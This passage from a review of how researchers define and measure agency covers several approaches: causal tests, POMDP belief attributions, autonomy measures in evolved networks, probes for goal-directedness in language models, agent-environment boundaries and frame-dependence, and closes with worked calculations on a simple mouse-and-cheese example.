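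This works for the slot machines and the mouse, but many systems don't act in separate rounds. Leventov adds that people can change their policy after a single event, so a model that lets policies change only between rounds may be wrong about agents that reflect on their actions. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes.

Running the experiments would be hard even with agreed labels. Kenton thinks the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs to test does. But to rule out an arrow between two variables, the published algorithm has to try every combination of values of all the others. With 20 variables of two values each, that is 2^18, or 262,144 combinations for each pair. Kenton suggests merging variables when the algorithm would take too long, and expects that this would still show whether there is any agent, though not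 how many there are. Everitt thinks the practical difficulty hardly matters, because he values the work for making clear which experiment would settle the question, even if nobody can run it yet.

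## Beliefs and goals inside the system

Russell and Norvig's rational agent acts on what it has observed and what it knew beforehand, but their definition includes no criterion for when something inside a machine counts as knowledge or belief. The causal definition also lacks one, because it tests only whether a system's policy changes. Some researchers have tried to supply a criterion by testing whether a machine's internal states change the way beliefs should. Others measure how much those states contribute to its actions, or train classifiers to look for signs of goals in a neural network.

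### When an internal state counts as a belief

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) describe a machine by its internal states, the output it gives in each state, and the rule for how inputs change its state. An observer then tries to interpret the machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose state the solver can only partly observe.

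A reading consists of a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a probability distribution over the hidden states to each internal state. If ψ(h | m) = 0.7, then the internal state m stands for a belief of 70% that the hidden state is h. The reading has to meet two conditions:

1. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If the machine is in state m, gives output a, receives input i and moves to state m′, then

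   ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) / Σ_h Σ_h″ κ(h″, i | h, a) ψ(h | m),

   where κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability, according to the POMDP, that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i.
2. The actions suit the beliefs. In each state, the machine's output is the best action in the POMDP for a solver with the belief ψ(m).

Biehl and Virgo propose calling a machine together with such a reading an agent. To show that such machines exist, they build one from Edward Sondik's 1978 solution to a small POMDP. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that directly represents the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output changes when the number passes 0.1188.

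Where Dennett asks whether talk of beliefs improves anyone's predictions, Biehl and Virgo ask only whether the interpretation is consistent. They assume that the observer already knows how the machine works inside, and admit that this is a strong assumption. The beliefs can be false, so a machine with the wrong model of its surroundings can act badly there and still pass this consistency test. The rewards are also part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

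### A machine that remembers one observation

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. At each step a machine receives a signal, "left" or "right", that is correct 80% of the time. It stores only the latest signal and points to the door it indicates. In the POMDP the observer has in mind, pointing to the correct door earns a point.

If someone redraws the prize's position before every signal, earlier signals give no information about where it is now. After the signal "left", the probability that the prize is on the left is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The stored "left" therefore stands for a belief of 0.8 that the prize is on the left, and pointing left is the best action, so this reading meets both conditions.

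If the prize never moves, old signals still matter. The table gives the correct belief after two signals in each case.

| Two signals, in order | What the machine stores | Probability of left, position redrawn | Probability of left, position fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Left | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Right, left | Left | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Left, right | Right | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Right, right | Right | 0.20 | 0.06 |

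With a fixed prize, the stored "left" would have to stand for 0.94 after one pair of signals and 0.50 after another, but it can stand for only one belief. Call that belief b. A second "left" leaves the machine in the same state, so Bayes' rule requires

b = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)),

and the only solutions are 0 and 1. If b is 1, no signal can change it, so the stored "right" must also stand for certainty that the prize is on the left. This dogmatic reading meets the first condition. It fails the second, because the machine would sometimes point right while certain of left. (If b is 0, the same happens with the doors swapped.) There is therefore no consistent reading of this machine as looking for a prize that stays put.

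This result doesn't depend on where the prize really is. Even if the prize never moves, an observer can interpret the machine as wrongly believing that someone redraws the prize's position at every step.

More memory helps, but no finite amount is enough for exact updating. A machine could count how many more "left" signals than "right" signals it has received. A lead of 1 would stand for a belief of 0.80, a lead of 2 for 0.94 and a lead of 3 for 0.985. Each further "left" should raise the belief, so the machine would need infinitely many states. A counter that stops at 3 violates Bayes' rule when the next "left" arrives. Biehl and Virgo deliberately leave approximate updating out of their definition, which keeps the mathematics simple but means that no real computer can be interpreted this way.

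In another respect, the definition is too broad. A POMDP with one hidden state and a constant reward fits every machine, even a stone, because there is nothing to be uncertain about and every action is optimal. The method is therefore better at ruling out a particular claim about what a machine believes and wants than at identifying agents.

### Attributing beliefs from behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) don't use the system's internal states. They assume that an observer knows the system's whole policy, and attribute to the system an imagined environment with a success signal that the system can't see. The system's goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If its policy is optimal for this environment, the observer may treat the environment as what the system believes and wants. The technical companion paper,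 *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contrasts this with Biehl and Virgo's method, which interprets the internal state.

Every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some imagined environment exactly when it is deterministic. This extends to beliefs the argument that every policy is rational for some performance measure, and they call it "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognising agents by their behaviour.

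Their more surprising result is about how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to room X, and otherwise fails and leads to room Y, which looks the same. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y only action B brings success. The system should choose B, which guarantees at least one success because the system has already succeeded if it is in X. Choosing A would leave the probability at 0.9.

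An observer using ordinary belief updating would say that the system is 90% sure it is in X, but the system acts as if it were certain it is in Y. Similarly, a woman who is fairly sure she locked her front door, but goes back to lock it anyway, acts like someone who knows it is open. McGregor and colleagues show that the attributed beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule if the observer assumes at each step that the system has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering because the goal affects the belief. Alternatively, the observer can rewrite the imagined environment so that success can happen only once, and then ordinary updating works. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer can't tell from it whether the system is 90% sure of X or certain of Y.

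Limited memory can rule out even these readings. In the "absent-minded driver" problem, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home, but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he always drives on, he misses both. The best he can do is toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. This optimal policy is random, and no attributed belief that updates by value-laden filtering is consistent with it.

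McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which permitted reading is best. They also point out that a person who believes a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the number of biscuits, squared, is 49. Their framework treats these beliefs as the same because both describe the same state of the world. It therefore describes what a system's behaviour is consistent with, not how the system reasons.

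Karl Friston's free energy principle, which comes from neuroscience and underlies work on "active inference", also treats internal states as beliefs. Unlike Biehl and Virgo's proposal, it allows approximate updating and derives the system's model from its actual environment. Biehl and Virgo point out that in Friston's original version, the model can't differ from that environment. Under that version, the one-observation machine with a fixed prize could not count as falsely believing that the prize moves. Neither Biehl and Virgo nor McGregor and colleagues tested these differences in definition on real systems.

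### Comparing measures of autonomy

Another approach is to measure how far a system's internal states, rather than its surroundings, determine what it does. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares many such measures on small simulated machines that do the same job with different internal structures.

Each machine has a network of on/off units, with up to four hidden units between its sensors and its motors. It has to follow a path on which symbols indicate left and right turns. Albantakis evolved the networks by mutation and selection, with 50 separate runs for each of three tasks. In the first task, two symbols have fixed meanings. In the second, the meanings change from trial to trial, so the machine has to find out which symbol means left and remember it. In the third, the meanings also change, and there are four possible symbols. She took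 one machine from the end of each run and kept the 97 that completed every path: 50 from the first task, 31 from the second and 16 from the third. All 97 also completed two new paths.

A₄, one of the five measures in the table, is the uncertainty about a machine's internal state that remains after an observer learns its last four sensor readings. If "0" always means left, the observer can infer almost the whole state from the readings, and A₄ is close to 0 bits. If the machine learned the meaning earlier in the trial, recent readings may not show which meaning it learned, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

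| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-motor information | How much the sensors reveal about the next movement | Lowest in the second task, where memory matters |
| A₄ from observed activity | Uncertainty about the internal state after four sensor readings | About 0 bits in the first task and 1 bit in the others, with little variation within a task |
| A₄ from interventions | The same, with all sensor states made equally likely | Large variation within each task |
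| Integrated information, Φ | How far the hidden units constrain one another as a single whole | Zero whenever no loop connects two or more hidden units |
| Internal share of causes | How much the hidden units contribute to the direct causes of movements | Large variation within each task, and no correlation with the other measures of autonomy |

The two versions of A₄ use the same formula, but their correlation is only 0.70. The first mostly reflects what the task demands, while the second also depends on how the network is built. Other measures disagree more sharply. For example, one successful machine from the first task has a high internal share of causes, although its Φ is zero and its A₄ from interventions is low. Another machine from that task has a low internal share and an intermediate A₄. Φ has no clear relation to measures of how little information flows into the system from outside,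 even though both are supposed to capture independence from the environment.

Albantakis favours the measures based on interventions, and concludes that two systems with the same behaviour can have very different degrees of autonomy. The experiment supports this conclusion less directly than it may seem, because the 97 machines are equally successful but don't all behave the same way. Some use compensatory strategies that take extra steps, and two machines from the third task have no working sensor for the turn symbols. Part of the variation within a task may therefore come from differences in behaviour. The comparison also has no independent standard of autonomy, so it can show that the measures disagree but not which is right.

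It is equally unclear whether memory should count. The extra bit in the second and third tasks probably records something the machine learned from its environment, and might disappear if the observer considered more past readings. Albantakis argues that memory still frees a system from its immediate surroundings and shouldn't be discounted entirely. She leaves open whether the free energy principle can apply to her machines, which adapt through evolution and have a fixed structure during their lives.

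*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* applies some of the same information measures to reinforcement learning agents. It splits them into a part due to the environment and a part due to the agent's own state, and checks the split by disturbing the agent. The results matched the researchers' intuitive idea of autonomy, which is encouraging but a weak test, because people's intuitions about autonomy differ.

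### Actions caused from within

The internal share of causes comes from earlier work on what causes a particular movement. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated machines that catch or avoid falling blocks depending on the blocks' size. For each movement, the researchers looked for the combination of sensors and hidden units whose state is more probable given the movement than without knowing it.

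In one case, a motor was off because one sensor and one hidden unit were both on. The strength of this cause was 1.415 bits, so knowing the motor's state makes this combination about 2.7 times as probable. Juel and colleagues divided this strength equally between the two units. Albantakis later used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The wiring diagram alone would not have shown that another sensor, though connected to both motors, played no part in this movement but contributed to a later one.

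Juel and colleagues expected harder conditions to produce machines whose actions came more from within. Machines with one sensor instead of two did have a larger share of internal causes. But among machines with two sensors, those given a harder set of blocks had weaker internal causes than those given the easy set, and their causes involved more units. These results cover only direct causes, one step back. When the researchers traced causes back up to 15 steps, both harder conditions differed clearly from the easy one.

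The answer can also depend on how finely one describes the machine. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) examined a block-catching machine that makes the right choice 97.7% of the time. One can describe its network as two sensors, three hidden units and two motors, or as 72 simple logic gates that update four times as often. Φ was higher for the coarser description. They found causes for parts of a movement at the level of gates, but found a cause for the whole movement only at the coarser level. Because they had built the gates to act in groups as single units, the example shows that this can happen but does not show that it is common.

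### Probing a network for goals

Modern neural networks are far too large for this kind of analysis, so researchers often use a probe to find out what a network represents. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise some property from the network's internal activity. Xu and Rivera wanted a probe for goal-directedness, but had no language models with known goals to train it on. They used models trained with sparse rewards as a substitute, because sparse rewards should require more planning ahead.

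The first probe for LLaMA-2-7B was trained on versions of the model that had learned from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with feedback on either one random token per text or every token. When tested on models trained on other mathematics problems, the probe gave the highest probability of sparse training to models with feedback on one token, a lower probability to those with feedback on ten, and the lowest to those with feedback on every token. A second probe, trained only on the ten-token and every-token versions, also placed the one-token models at the sparse end.

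The probes evidently detect something that carries over between sets of problems, but it may have little to do with goals. A model that gets feedback on one token per text receives much less feedback in total and presumably changes less in training. A probe that detected only the amount of change could produce the same ranking. One could check this by training the one-token model on many more texts, until both models had received the same amount of feedback. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and say that the true answer is hard to establish when definitions of goal-directedness vary.

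Rajcic and Søgaard grant that looking inside a model seems to solve some of the problems of judging by behaviour. Instead of defining a goal in advance, researchers can collect examples of goal-directed systems and hope that a probe trained on them generalises. But researchers still have to label the examples. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a creature that wants cheese with olives, but not cheese by itself, wants cheese. Researchers who haven't decided can't label that creature, and they can't use the probe to settle the question.

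Even with good labels, a probe would show only that the network's activity contains certain information. The theorem about learned models of the environment has the same limit. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers would have to change the part of the activity that carries it and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

### Is behaviour enough?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is an agent. If researchers infer agency only from behaviour, a system that merely imitates an agent will pass as one. An ability may also not show in behaviour. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain may be unable to carry out an intended action because the body is constrained.

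They propose a necessary condition based on how a system processes its inputs, and divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems have no memory, and their output depends only on the present input and outside influences.
- Class II systems have an internal state that reflects past inputs, but a fixed rule for responding.
- Class III systems also change the rule as a result of their own activity.

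A Class III system uses its current rule T_t to respond to input I_t with output R_t = T_t[I_t], plus some noise, and then updates the rule to T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t). Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

They illustrate the classes with three simulations. The first is a thermostat, although its switch follows a timer instead of the temperature. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third is a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. When the researchers applied an input whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive memristor's sensitivity increased, while the ordinary one's settled at a constant value. They measured these differences in simple circuits and did not test whether the classes separate agents from non-agents in any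 other way.

The experiment also weakens their case against relying on behaviour, because they detected memory and adaptation by comparing inputs with outputs. It supports choosing the inputs carefully instead of watching a system in ordinary use. The poker example supports the same thing, since an observer who watched the player over thousands of hands would recognise the skill without looking inside the player's head.

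The border between Class II and Class III is also somewhat unclear, because the update rule G is itself fixed. One can treat T_t as part of the internal state and describe the whole system by a single unchanging rule, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues have a similar problem with thermostats. They place on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The causal definition had the same difficulty separating mechanisms from ordinary variables.

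## Where the agent ends, and whether agency depends on the observer's choices

Every method so far requires a boundary between a system and its surroundings. The usual textbook diagram shows the agent and the environment as two boxes, with one arrow carrying observations to the agent and another carrying actions to the environment. The diagram doesn't specify what belongs in each box.

### Drawing the line where control stops

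The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) assigns to the environment everything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. The study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reproduce the passage. By this rule, the boundary between agent and environment usually lies inside the body. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and eyes. The reward also belongs to the environment, even if the body computes it, presumably because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The boundary doesn't depend on how much the agent knows, so the rules of chess are part of the environment even for a player who knows them perfectly, because the player can't change them.

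The rule suits an engineer who is building a learner and already knows which part makes the decisions. It is harder to apply to a finished system, because one has to identify the agent before asking what it can change. Taken literally, the rule also leaves very little inside the agent. A language model can't change its own weights after training, so the weights would belong to its environment even though they determine how it behaves.

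*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) notes that a simple learning program may be one long list of instructions, with no part that is clearly the agent. It says people draw boundaries around relatively connected and stable parts because this helps them describe what is going on. The boundary may also move. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a learner driver decides how far to press the clutch, while an experienced driver decides to change gear.

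Reinforcement learning researchers have said little about such questions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. They list the boundary between agent and environment among the open problems.

### When moving the line changes the best policy

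Moving the agent's boundary can change what counts as an action. If the phone-operating agent is the language model alone, its actions are pieces of text. If it also includes the parser, its actions are clicks and drags, and a reply that contains no valid command does not count as an action.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can also change the best policy, as Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the picture on the screen before they process it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment, and the program runs the same way either way.

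The following game has the same structure as an example in Jiang's appendix. A player walks down one of two corridors, then opens either a red or a blue box, one of which contains a prize. The prize is in the red box 60% of the time after the first corridor and 90% of the time after the second. The full picture shows a tiny mark on the box with the prize, but the mark disappears when the software shrinks the picture.

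| Shrinking belongs to | What the agent observes | Best chance of the prize, first corridor | Best chance of the prize, second corridor | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Full picture with the mark | 100% | 100% | Either corridor, then the marked box |
| The environment | Small picture without the mark | 60% | 90% | Second corridor, then the red box |

A machine that always takes the second corridor and opens the red box wins 90% of the time wherever one draws the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang notes that the expected return of a fixed policy never depends on this boundary. But under the textbook definition, the machine is perfectly rational if the shrinking belongs to the environment and irrational if it belongs to the agent.

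This can cause trouble when one program learns by imitating another. A player who can see the mark has no reason to prefer the second corridor, so a program that imitates this player without seeing the mark may learn to take the first. Researchers have trained networks to imitate search programs that restart a game from a copy of the computer's memory. Such a copy can include the state of the random number generator, which the network never sees.

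In the extreme case, the modeller puts every random number the game will need into its starting state. The game is then deterministic, and the optimal policy plays like someone who knows the result of every coin toss in advance. Russell and Norvig's distinction between rationality and omniscience therefore holds only if the agent's observations exclude those numbers.

Jiang avoids the problem by fixing the set of functions the learner can represent and defining the best result relative to that set. Bounded optimality gives a similar answer. If the shrinking step is a fixed part of the machine, no program it can run has access to the mark, so the policy of taking the second corridor and opening the red box is optimal again.

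### Markov blankets and self-prediction

Some researchers try to find the boundary by studying how the parts of a world influence one another. One proposal uses Markov blankets. A blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

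A cell's membrane is a natural candidate. Friston's free energy principle uses such blankets to mark off systems.

Blankets are too common to identify a system on their own. In a row of five dominoes where one domino can knock over only the next, each of the three middle dominoes is a blanket between those before it and those after it. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Life*, report the worry that, without further constraints, everything might count as a system under the free energy principle. They also see an advantage in allowing systems at several scales, because societies, people and cells can then all be agents at once. An observer who wants to single out one system has to add another criterion after choosing the variables.

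David Krakauer and colleagues proposed an information theory of individuality in 2020. As Baltieri and colleagues summarise it, one looks for parts of the world that predict their own future. If S is a candidate system and E is its environment, two possible measures are

I(S_t; S_{t+1}) and I(S_t; S_{t+1} | E_t).

The measure on the left is how much information the system's present state gives about its next state. The measure on the right is how much information the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the state of the environment. The two can disagree completely, as these simple cases show.

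| Candidate system | Self-prediction, in bits | Self-prediction given the environment, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp that shows whether it was raining a minute ago | 0.53 | 0 |
| A lamp that someone flips each minute if a coin lands heads | 0 | 1 |
| A stone that is black or white with equal probability and never changes colour | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, rain and dry weather are equally common, and the rain lamp is predictable only because the weather stays the same from one minute to the next 90% of the time. The other lamp's state matters a great deal, but only to someone who also knows how the coin landed. The stone gets the highest score possible for something with two states, so a high score may mean only that a thing persists. Its score would be 0 if all such stones were white. The observer therefore has to choose the candidates, the variables, the length of a time step and the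 range of cases. The result measures individuality, which is only one of the conditions for agency.

### Patterns that hold together

Movement creates a further problem. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, a "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid, so its cells keep changing. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that an agent therefore can't be a fixed set of variables, which is how the textbook diagram represents it. Methods that look for structures one moment at a time also don't determine which of two similar gliders, if either, has survived a collision. Biehl finds the same gap in Friston's 2013 account of Markov blankets.

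Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend over both space and time. Every part of a pattern must make the other parts more probable, which Biehl tests in three steps.

1. Split the pattern x into parts x_1, …, x_k.
2. Calculate log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x_1) × … × p(x_k)) ], which is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance.
3. Repeat this for every possible split and take the lowest value. If it is positive, the pattern is an entity.

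Suppose that two cells are each black 10% of the time and both black 5% of the time. If they were independent, both would be black 1% of the time, so the score is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and the black pair is an entity. Suppose also that a third cell is black half the time regardless of the other two. All three are then black 2.5% of the time, as expected when the third cell is independent of the pair. Splitting the pattern into the pair and the third cell therefore gives a score of 0, so the three-cell pattern is not an entity.

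A pattern of ten cells can be divided up in over 115,000 ways, and Biehl calculates results only for worlds with two variables and three time steps. The method also identifies things that aren't agents, such as soap bubbles, as Biehl points out, and the thesis doesn't define goals. The thesis takes the variables and the laws of the world as given, and Biehl says that which patterns count as entities is "a matter of choice". Even after that choice, what an entity perceives may be ambiguous. Two entities with the same past can occur together, so the observer has to decide which possible futures to compare. In one of Biehl's examples, two such decisions gave slightly different perceptions.

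### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They take the four conditions for agency that they adapted from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each requires a prior choice:

1. **Individuality.** Nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and important quantities change with the boundary.
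2. **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables the model contains.
3. **Normativity.** Every system that produces outputs fits some goal, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
4. **Adaptivity.** Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count.

A system has agency if, given a boundary, it meets the other three conditions. Abel and colleagues conclude that every judgement about agency depends on these four choices, which together make up a reference frame.

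For individuality, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick can belong to the person who holds it or to that person's surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. One might object that a different boundary simply picks out a different system. A man may weigh 75 kg without his rucksack and 90 kg with it, and this casts no doubt on his weight. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone. (They cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the claim that the optimal policy depends on the boundary. That proposition is about whether data can verify a theoretical assumption, but the corridor example supports the claim.)

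There is good evidence that the choice of variables can matter. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own causal method, and relabelling the variables in the cheese world changes the method's result. But some choices are mistakes that an experiment can reveal, such as listing a timer's signal as a home assistant's action.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) aims to explain how a system initiates its own actions. It describes this as more promising than the intentional stance, where the judgment of whether a system is an agent may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. But the paper also distinguishes four levels of agency and says researchers may disagree about which of them qualify, so that choice is still left to the observer.

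The argument about goals is the strongest of the four, because many different goals fit the same behaviour. Abel and colleagues add that this holds when nobody intervenes. Moving the cheese can rule out goals that a record of past behaviour leaves open, but the observer still needs a reason to dismiss a reward of zero, which no experiment can rule out.

The case that adaptivity depends on the observer is weaker. It turns on whether a system is adaptive if it only responds to inputs, or whether its rule for responding must also change. The same ambiguity arises with the textbook's cleaner. "Adaptivity" seems more like a word with two meanings than a single property that varies with the observer. In every frame, a thermostat responds to the temperature but doesn't learn.

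The conclusion is also broader than the premises. Abel and colleagues claim that some, or many, or nearly all systems get different verdicts in different frames, but conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. A system that fails one condition under every reasonable choice is not an agent in any reasonable frame. The thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, for example, neither responds nor learns, so its verdict stays the same even if one has to state a frame first.

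Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. No proof seems to have been published as of October 2026. A proof would have to specify which frames are admissible, since allowing every conceivable frame would make the result trivial.

### Relative, arbitrary and not objective

The claim that agency is relative to a frame does not imply that the choice of frame is arbitrary, and neither claim implies that agency is not objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Speed is therefore relative to a frame, but everyone who uses the same frame will measure the same speed.

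Agency could be relative to a frame in the same way as velocity. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a maximum entropy goal-directedness of 0.19 for a given set of variables and a given utility function, and anyone who does the calculation correctly will get this number. But agency lacks a general rule for converting results from one frame to another, like adding 100 km/h to a velocity to account for the train's motion. There are only partial rules, such as Jiang's result that a fixed policy's return doesn't depend on the boundary, and MacDermott and colleagues' theorem that a system's score for a distant goal can't exceed its score for an intermediate variable that carries all the relevant information.

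Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument only shows that someone has to choose, and that person could have good reasons for the choice. They seem to allow for this when they ask how to choose an appropriate frame and say it is unclear which principles are defensible.

Rajcic and Søgaard make the strongest claim, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. That makes goal-directedness relative to a model, but the fit between a model and a system can still be objective. For example, whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but anyone can check by trying the key.

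They also argue that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions in its own context. If so, a system may have no single true goal, though whether the predictions succeed is still a matter of fact.

They also argue that a goal is partly outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese although it is aware only of looking for something yellow. This is a good reason not to look for goals only inside the mouse's head, but an observer could still measure the goal by offering the mouse a choice between white cheese and a yellow sponge.

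To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The second classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, though they acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault. The result is a reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but there was still a fact about which task each network had learned, because the researchers had assigned it. One could presumably identify that task by giving the network examples from both tasks and seeing which ones it classified correctly.

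Their best argument concerns vagueness, as with the creature that wants cheese only with olives. However, a vague word can still have clear cases, just as some men are certainly bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating these measures as useful heuristics, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are appropriate. That advice is sound whether or not the stronger thesis is true. They would prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations instead and observe, for instance, how persistently they act. Researchers would then not have to specify a goal in advance, but they would still have to decide what counts as persistence and where each system ends. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

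### Reasons to prefer one frame

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing frames: prefer those that predict or explain the most. In Bohr's example, this rule would make the stick part of a blind man while he feels his way along a pavement, because the stick and his hand then move as one and he responds to what the tip touches. When he puts the stick down to eat, including it no longer helps predict or explain what he does.

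This rule needs a safeguard, because the frame also determines what is being predicted. A modeller who records only whether a thermostat is still attached to the wall will make almost perfect predictions. To compare frames fairly, one would have to use each to predict the same record, such as everything that appears on a phone's screen in the next minute, and penalise those that need a more complicated model. Someone still has to choose the record, but that is a much smaller choice than the whole frame.

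Another reason to prefer a frame is that its variables are easy to intervene on. A causal test of agency works only if the experimenter can change one variable without changing the others, so variables that nobody can manipulate separately count against a frame.

Where to draw the boundary of an agent often depends on the purpose of the question. A researcher who wants to know what training did to a language model should draw it around the model. A regulator who wants to know whether a product might delete a user's files should include the parser and the permissions, because the model's text can't affect the files without them. The two may reach different conclusions without disagreeing, since they are asking about different systems.

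If several frames suit the purpose, an observer can try them all and report which results change. The machine in the corridor game succeeds 90% of the time in both frames but counts as rational in only one.

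## The measures compared on one example

In the cheese world from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and then goes left or right. This example is small enough to work out most of these measures by hand. Suppose there are five mice: one always goes to the cheese, one goes to it 80% of the time whichever side it is on, one tosses a coin, one always goes left, and one always goes away from the cheese. If the performance measure rewards reaching the cheese, only the first mouse is rational in the textbook sense.

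### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that a mouse gets the cheese, which is 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the five mice. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, expected utility is 2p − 1.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) towards the cheese also depends only on p here. It equals

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. For the 80% mouse this is 0.69 − 0.18 − 0.32 = 0.19 nats.

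Empowerment is the same for all five mice. Once a mouse has seen the cheese, only one of the two directions leads to it. Two actions with two distinguishable outcomes give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, whichever action the mouse chooses.

The entropy of the action given the observation measures how unpredictable a mouse's action is to someone who also sees the cheese. It is 0 for the three mice with fixed rules and 1 bit for the coin-tosser. For the 80% mouse it is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits.

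The probability that a mouse is an agent comes from a simplified version of the method Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. Each mouse plays ten rounds, five with the cheese on each side.

1. The agent hypothesis has one goal, reaching the cheese, and treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the mouse goes to the cheese k times, the probability of its ten choices is k!(10 − k)!/11!.
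2. The device hypothesis has one context for each side and learns separately how the mouse responds in each. If the mouse goes left m times in the five rounds of one context, the probability of those choices is m!(5 − m)!/6!. Multiplying the results for the two sides gives the device's likelihood.
3. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so the probability of "agent" is the agent's likelihood divided by the sum of both.

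For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the likelihoods are 1/11 for the agent and 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 for the device, so the probability of "agent" is 36/47, or 0.77. The mouse that always goes away has the same two likelihoods. The 80% mouse, with four correct choices on each side, has likelihoods of 1/495 for the agent and 1/900 for the device. If the coin-tosser makes three correct choices on one side and two on the other, its likelihoods are 1/2,772 and 1/3,600. The mouse that always goes left is also right five times out of ten, so its agent likelihood is again 1/2,772, but its device likelihood is much higher, at 1/36.

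| Policy | Expected utility | MEG towards the cheese, in nats | Empowerment over getting the cheese, in bits | Entropy of the action given the observation, in bits | Probability of "agent" after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the cheese | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| To the cheese 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
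| Always away from the cheese | −1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |

### The rational mouse fails a test of choice

Hafez and colleagues require an agent's action to be partly unpredictable from the state it acts on. The rational mouse fails this test because it always goes to the cheese. Only the 80% mouse and the coin-tosser pass, but their unpredictability is a defect in this world because one direction is always better.

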